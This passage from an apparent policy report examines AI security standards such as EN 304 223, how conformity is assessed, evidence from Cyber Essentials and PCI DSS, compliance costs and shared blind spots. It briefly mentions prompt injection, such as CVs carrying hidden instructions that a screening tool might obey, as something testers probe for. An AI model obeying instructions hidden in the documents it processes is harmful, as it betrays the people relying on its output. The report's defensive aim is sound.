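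Another option is to write "should" instead of "shall", so that organisations can depart from a recommendation when they have a better idea. This has a limited effect. The old German text said only that passwords "SHOULD be changed at appropriate intervals" and gave no number, yet in 2019 a third of the companies surveyed forced a change every 90 days. Some were still defending regular changes three years after the recommendation was removed. Suppliers also have little freedom to ignore a recommendation when their customers insist on it.

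A review date forces someone to look at the rule again, but an outdated rule can still survive the review. The German office publishes a new edition of its security guidance every year, yet it kept regular password changes in the guidance until 2020, ten years after Zhang and colleagues published their results. A stronger version would make a rule expire unless its writers could show that it still works, but a good rule could then lapse because a committee was late, as CEN and CENELEC have been with the AI standards. A firm review date matters even more for any of those standards that skip the final vote.

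Writers can also put the parts most likely to change, such as a list of current attacks on agents and the defences that have held up best against them, in an annex that is updated separately. Updates would then be published sooner, but organisations might still be slow to act on them. Gerlitz and colleagues give the example of MD5, a method of scrambling stored passwords that researchers had shown by 2008 to be broken. In one large public database of breaches, about 30% of those that exposed passwords in 2021 and 2022 involved passwords stored with MD5.

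Making a change to a standard cheaper to adopt can help more than publishing it sooner. In 2015, about 32% of the pages visited in Firefox supported encrypted connections. Around that time, Let's Encrypt, a new organisation, began giving website owners the necessary certificates for free. By 2022, nearly 80% of web servers supported encryption. The two figures measure slightly different things, and official advice had also changed, but removing the cost very likely made a difference. For AI, a free tool that converts settings from one agent protocol to another could do more to help companies switch than an instruction in a new annex.

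All these remedies make a rule less definite, or at least less permanent, which has its own drawback. In comments that NIST summarised in April, readers called the draft profile's phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" ambiguous and warned that it could hide places where AI does change the risk. A regulated company might also take it to include legal requirements. One suggestion was to agree minimum standards for areas such as agents' permissions and tests of recovery after an attack. NIST instead preferred "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." The new wording is clearer about what the writers found, but it gives a company no more help in deciding what to do.

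The decision rule can show when vagueness is worthwhile. Take the first illustration, where a specific rule brings a benefit of 1 a month for 18 months if it is right, and a loss of 30 if it is wrong and has to be undone. Suppose a vaguer rule brings only half the benefit, because some organisations misread it or do the minimum, but has a 10% chance of being wrong and a loss of only 10 if it is. Its expected value is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 10, or 7.1. The specific rule's expected value is 18 − 48q, where q is its chance of being wrong, so it is better if q is below about 23%. These numbers are also invented, but they suggest that writers should be specific where they are confident and vague only where they are not. EN 304 223 is often as vague about well-understood controls, such as access rights, as it is about newer ones.

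A standard for agents could follow this advice by defining some duties now. Developers and operators would have to list every tool an agent can use, remove the permissions it doesn't need, record its actions, and test whether hostile text can make it break its limits. An annex that expires after a year could recommend particular filters and protocols. A small company would know what to do on the first day, and it wouldn't fail an audit for replacing a filter that no longer worked.

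## Whether standards improve security and what duplicate compliance costs

Conformity assessment can show that an organisation follows a security standard, but not that the standard makes attacks rarer or less damaging. EU law defines conformity assessment as demonstrating whether a product, process, organisation or person fulfils specified requirements (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*).

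### Who does the checking

In a self-declaration, an organisation checks its own work and states that it conforms. This is cheap and quick, but customers have to trust the organisation's honesty and competence. An outside audit gives them more assurance if the auditor is competent. In accredited certification, a national accreditation body assesses and monitors the company that issues the certificate, but that company still has a contract with the organisation it is judging. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for relying on private assessors in this position.

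For many high-risk systems, though, the AI Act doesn't require an outside assessor. A company that sells a CV-screening tool has to assess the tool itself, because the Act prescribes "internal control" for employment, education and several other fields. Suppliers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can also choose internal control, but only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they generally need a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has designated. Because the European standards are late, a face-recognition company could need an outside assessment, but the delay doesn't affect who checks the CV tool.

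### What a certificate covers

In July 2026 Suprema, which makes biometric door-access systems, received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management of AI. An accredited body examined the company's policies, accountability, risk controls and oversight (Lagonsin, 2026, *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*). A hospital buying the system would learn from the certificate that Suprema has a process for managing risk, but not how often the system would unlock a door for someone holding up a photograph of a nurse.

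Testers have to attack a product to find out how well it resists attacks. They could try a few hundred photographs and masks on a face-recognition door reader, or send a recruiter's CV-screening tool CVs with hidden instructions, and count how many succeed. The result would apply only to the attacks they tried and the version they tested. A management certificate remains relevant after an update because it covers the process for making updates, but it reveals little about any particular model.

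Certifiers have begun to sell more checks on products. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) describes new schemes from BSI, which already certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. One covers the performance of large language models. Buyers should ask what the performance test includes, because a model that answers ordinary questions accurately can still obey an instruction hidden in a CV.

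Zorz (2026), in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, points out that a product certificate shows what someone evaluated, in which version and configuration, but not whether the product is secure today. This is a bigger problem for AI than for most software, because a chatbot built on another company's model can change when that company updates the model, even if the chatbot's owner does nothing.

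ETSI (2026) makes a similar argument for TS 104 008, its specification for automated, continuous conformity assessment. A program can detect within minutes that someone has replaced a model or given an agent a new permission. It is much less useful for deciding whether the agent needed that permission, so continuous checking suits a standard's exact rules better than its vague ones.

### Turning EN 304 223 into checks

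EN 304 223 sets requirements but doesn't explain how an assessor should judge them. TS 104 216 gives guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against EN 304 223's provisions. Hall, who works for the UK government department that developed the code behind the standard, calls the requirements "clear, testable" in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, but that description fits some provisions much better than others.

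| Requirement | What an assessor could check | How clear the result would be |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities (5.2.2-4) | Whether outsiders can find the policy | Clear |
| Release hashes of model components (5.2.4-1.2) | Whether each hash matches its file | Clear |
| Keep a comprehensive inventory of assets (5.2.1-1) | Whether a sample of systems in use appears in it | Fairly clear, though the sample could miss something |
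| Re-run evaluations on released models before using them (5.2.3-3) | Whether results exist for the right version | Clear that the organisation ran them, less clear that they were any good |
| Apply controls to the risks found, considering cost and the organisation's tolerance for risk (5.1.3-1.3) | Whether decisions follow the organisation's own policy | The organisation sets much of the pass mark |
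| Withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2) | Whether testers can break in | Depends on the testers' skill and time |

The provision in the fifth row is the most awkward for an assessor, because an operator with a high tolerance for risk could leave a serious weakness in place, document the decision and still comply. TS 104 216 can't raise the requirement, but it could specify what evidence the operator must produce and how an assessor should sample it. Two assessors would then be more likely to reach the same verdict on the same company.

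TS 104 216 was still in development in mid-January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. In July, it was not among the four documents shown on *TC SAI*, the web page of the responsible ETSI committee, though that page shows only a selection. Without an agreed method for assessing conformity, a company's claim to conform depends heavily on how the company or its auditor interprets the text.

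Figures on the use of EN 304 223 are also scarce. ETSI promised businesses lower compliance costs in May 2026 but gave no number of users or certificates. Europe's national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text as a national standard. Adoption makes it official in their countries, but following it remains voluntary for companies.

### Evidence from an older baseline

Cyber Essentials, the UK government's scheme for ordinary cybersecurity, has been running for more than ten years and offers better evidence. It requires five types of technical control, such as firewalls and software updates, meant to stop common internet attacks. At the basic level, organisations complete a self-assessment, which a certifier verifies. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, independent testers also check a sample of their systems against the same rules. Certificates last a year.

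The most direct test of the controls is a 2015 study by Such and colleagues. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports that the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-originating vulnerabilities in that study, and that none were mitigated without them. This is good evidence that the controls address the right weaknesses. The study doesn't show how well companies maintain the controls all year, or how many attacks start in other ways, such as an employee giving away a password.

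Insurance data comes closer to measuring actual harm. In the 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK's cybersecurity minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones. The government's National Cyber Security Centre gave an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims in its 2023 review, according to *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) by CyberSmart, which sells help with certification.

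The change from 80% to 92% fewer claims means that certified organisations' claims relative to others fell by more than half, from a fifth as many to about a twelfth. The controls are unlikely to have improved that much in so short a time, so a change in the data or the method is a more plausible explanation. The two figures may also measure different things, since one organisation can make several claims and counting claims is not the same as counting the organisations that make them.

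The number of insurance claims also depends on how firms got their cover. Many certifiers include a policy with the certificate, often for free. A small firm that never asked for cover may forget it has any, or decide that a minor incident isn't worth a claim. If the 92% figure compares such firms with companies that chose and paid for a policy, part of the difference reflects how likely firms are to claim rather than how often they are attacked.

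The number of attacks in the country can't show whether the scheme works either. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* contrasts the minister's praise for the scheme with attacks at record highs, and reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, about 0.6%, held a certificate in February 2024. Even if certification had prevented 92% of incidents at those organisations, and they were otherwise typical, the national total would have fallen by less than 0.6%, which is too small a change to notice in the statistics.

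### Careful firms and certified firms

A firm that already updates its software and trains its staff will find a certificate easier to get and is probably more inclined to seek one. It would also have fewer incidents than other firms without the certificate. This selection bias can produce a large difference in incident rates between certified and uncertified firms even if certification has no effect.

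Suppose 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified firms are careful, the claim rate for certified firms is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. If only 20% of uncertified firms are careful, the rate for uncertified firms is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.2%. Certified firms are 77% less likely to claim, even though certification has no effect on claims.

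If certification halved every certified firm's risk, their rate would fall to 0.95% and the difference would be 88%. An insurer looking only at the totals could easily credit the scheme with the full 88%, when the true effect was 50%. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to the real figures, so the 92% is compatible with either a large benefit or a much smaller one.

An evaluation that the UK government commissioned from Pye Tait Consulting gives some reason to suspect a selection effect. The company surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never been certified, and interviewed 33 of the users. Users thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without certification. The company suggests that these users may be more inclined towards security anyway, or overconfident about what they would have done.

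Users also rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for organisations that had never been certified. Pye Tait Consulting interprets this as greater awareness of risk among users. That may be right, but organisations that are already worried are also more likely to apply for a certificate, and a survey at one point in time can't distinguish between the two explanations.

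Most of the other results are opinions. For instance, 82% of users were confident that the controls protect against common threats, and 88% said the scheme had improved their understanding of how to reduce their risks. Respondents had usually spent time and money on certification, so they had some reason to think well of it. They can report what they learned more reliably than they can judge whether the controls prevented attacks.

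Looking at why firms got certified could reduce the bias. Some do so only because a customer's contract requires it, and Pye Tait Consulting asked users for their main reason. If those firms also made far fewer claims than similar firms whose customers didn't require certification, carefulness would be a less convincing explanation.

The American retailer Target passed its assessment under PCI DSS, the payment-card security standard, in September 2013. About two months later, attackers began stealing some 40 million card numbers from its systems. The breach shows that a recent certificate guarantees little, though one case doesn't prove that the standard is useless.

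Investigations of breached companies alone cannot show that complying with PCI DSS prevents breaches. Defenders of the standard can argue that a breached company must have stopped complying after its assessment. Verizon, which sells assessments against the standard, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant at the time of the breach. But investigators look for failures after a breach, and a company with thousands of computers will nearly always have one somewhere. They would also have to examine similar unbreached companies just as thoroughly.

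Researchers studying ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, face both problems. They also have to check what each certificate covers, because a company can certify one department and be breached in another.

### The cost of proving it repeatedly

In 2023, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked companies and others how overlapping cybersecurity rules affected them. It received 86 responses, many from trade associations, and published a summary in June 2024. Respondents said inconsistent and duplicate rules raised their costs and harmed security, because staff spent time on paperwork they could have spent on defence. The office has no commercial interest in the findings, but the respondents were mostly subject to the rules they criticised, and organisations with no complaint had little reason to reply.

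The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, has reported that the banks' heads of cybersecurity spend 30% to 50% of their time on regulatory compliance. This figure covers all compliance, including work that a bank would have to do under a single rule, so it doesn't measure how much time a single standard would save. Banks are also among the most heavily regulated businesses, and the head of cybersecurity at a software company probably spends a much smaller share of their time on compliance.

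A company can measure how much of its compliance work is duplicated by recording the hours spent on each assessment. If three customers each require a different assessment, and each assessment takes 200 hours of staff time, the total is 600 hours. If half the time on each assessment goes on evidence that the other assessors would also accept, reusing that evidence reduces the total to 400 hours, because the second and third assessments take 100 hours each. If all three customers accepted a single assessment, the total would be 200 hours. For a company with one security engineer, the difference between 600 hours and 200 is nearly a quarter of a working year.

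In this example, half of the saving comes from reusing evidence, which a company can do on its own with a common set of controls. The other half depends on the authorities. The American inquiry distinguished harmonisation, in which authorities agree on the same rules, from reciprocity, in which one authority accepts another's assessment. Without reciprocity, a company that follows a single standard could still have to prove its compliance three times.

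This matters for EN 304 223 because ETSI has put considerable work into comparing the standard's requirements with others. Cadzow (2025), in *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, says that the earlier version maps to most of the requirements in the AI Act, and ETSI has since mapped the standard to NIST's Cyber AI Profile and Singapore's guidelines. These mappings should help a company find evidence it already has, but they don't oblige an American customer to accept a European assessment.

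The number of schemes is growing. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* describes a planned certificate in AI governance for the telecoms industry. Crowell's *AI and Cybersecurity Under the Spotlight* reports that the UK government is creating a certification scheme for its separate code on software security. A British company that sells an AI tool to telephone networks might reasonably want both certificates and one for ISO/IEC 42001, but none of the three would certify compliance with EN 304 223.

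A second assessment can still find weaknesses that the first missed. If two assessors each have an independent 60% chance of finding a particular weakness, together they have an 84% chance. The benefit shrinks if both look at the same exported list of permissions, and it disappears if both only read the policy. A company that has to pay for two assessments would get more from one process review and one attempt to break into its system than from two process reviews.

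### Evidence on AI itself

Evidence on AI security standards mostly concerns whether companies take any AI security measures at all. In a survey for the UK government, published in May 2024, nearly half of the businesses said they had no cybersecurity practices specific to AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*, an account of a discussion of the UK's AI code, reports that many organisations deploying AI were barely aware of the security risks specific to it. For these companies, adopting any standard may matter more than whether there is one or several.

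The Cyber Essentials figures don't show whether one standard works better than several partial frameworks. Among organisations that had never been certified, 72% used no other security scheme or standard, so the comparison is largely between one baseline and none. Pye Tait Consulting's survey offers a start on a better comparison, because the scheme was the only outside assurance for 53% of users, while others had more. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*, a summary of the evaluation, reports that larger organisations with other standards also benefit from it. But large organisations attract more attacks and employ more security staff, so simply comparing the two groups' incidents would mostly measure the effect of size.

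To make a proper comparison for AI, researchers would recruit companies about to deploy similar systems, such as customer-service agents, and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would get help adopting EN 304 223, and the second would get equally good help combining NIST's documents with the OWASP lists. The third would carry on as usual and get help later. All the companies would record the hours they spent. After six months, testers who didn't know which group a company belonged to would attack all the systems in the same way.

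Random assignment would address selection bias by spreading careful companies across the groups. Researchers would have to count every company in its original group, even if it gave up. Otherwise, a set of documents so complicated that only the best companies finished it would look effective.

A study that counted real incidents would need far too many companies. If 5% of the third group had an incident in a year and a standard halved that to 2.5%, the study would need about 900 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The difference between the two approaches is likely to be smaller, and detecting a difference between 2.5% and 2% would take nearly 14,000 companies in each group.

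Test attacks are more practical because they succeed more often. If the testers broke into 60% of the systems in one group and 45% in another, about 170 companies per group would be enough to detect the difference. But testers use attacks somebody has already thought of, and those are the attacks the standards are most likely to cover. Researchers could reduce this problem by including attacks discovered after the companies had finished their work.

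### A shared blind spot

If every company follows the same standard and the standard misses an attack, they may all be vulnerable to it. An attacker who finds the gap in one company can try the same method on the next. The old rule requiring regular password changes had a somewhat similar effect.

If 1,000 companies all follow one security standard, and that standard has a 10% chance of missing a new kind of attack, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are exposed and a 90% chance that none are. Suppose the companies are instead split evenly among ten standards, each with a 10% chance of missing the attack, independently of the others. The average number of companies exposed is 100 in both cases. But with ten standards, the chance that all 1,000 are exposed falls from 10% to one in ten billion, while the chance that at least 100 are exposed rises from 10% to 65%.

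Following a second framework may protect a company against an attack that the first missed. If each framework had a 10% chance of missing an attack, three independent frameworks would all miss it only once in a thousand times. But AI security frameworks are far from independent, because many draw on the same material from NIST and OWASP. If half of the 10% risk came from a gap in these shared sources, following three frameworks would reduce the risk only to about 5%.

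EN 304 223 has no rule on which of an AI agent's actions need a person's approval, so companies that did only what it requires could all leave out the same safeguard. The standard's vague wording gives some accidental protection, because companies that decide for themselves what is "appropriate" will make different mistakes. That protection is weaker if they all buy the same model and filter, which they could do whether there is one standard or several.

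Efforts to avoid duplicate assessments can also leave some risks unassessed. The European Commission wanted to spare manufacturers a second procedure for AI, so the AI Act relies on existing product laws for goods such as machinery and toys. An AI safety component in one of these products counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and three colleagues argue that this does not properly account for risks specific to AI. A product that seemed harmless under the old rules can stay outside the high-risk category even if adding AI gives attackers a new way to interfere with it. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which oversees outside assessors, but they write in their own names.

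On the other hand, a single standard is easier to correct once someone finds a gap. ETSI would have to amend only one text, and every company that follows it would know where to look, whereas with ten standards, ten committees have to notice the problem, and the slowest may take years. Even ETSI would be too slow for an attack already under way, since the approval procedure alone for EN 304 223 took three months, from September to December 2025. A warning would have to reach companies some other way, and those with an up-to-date inventory could find the affected systems sooner.
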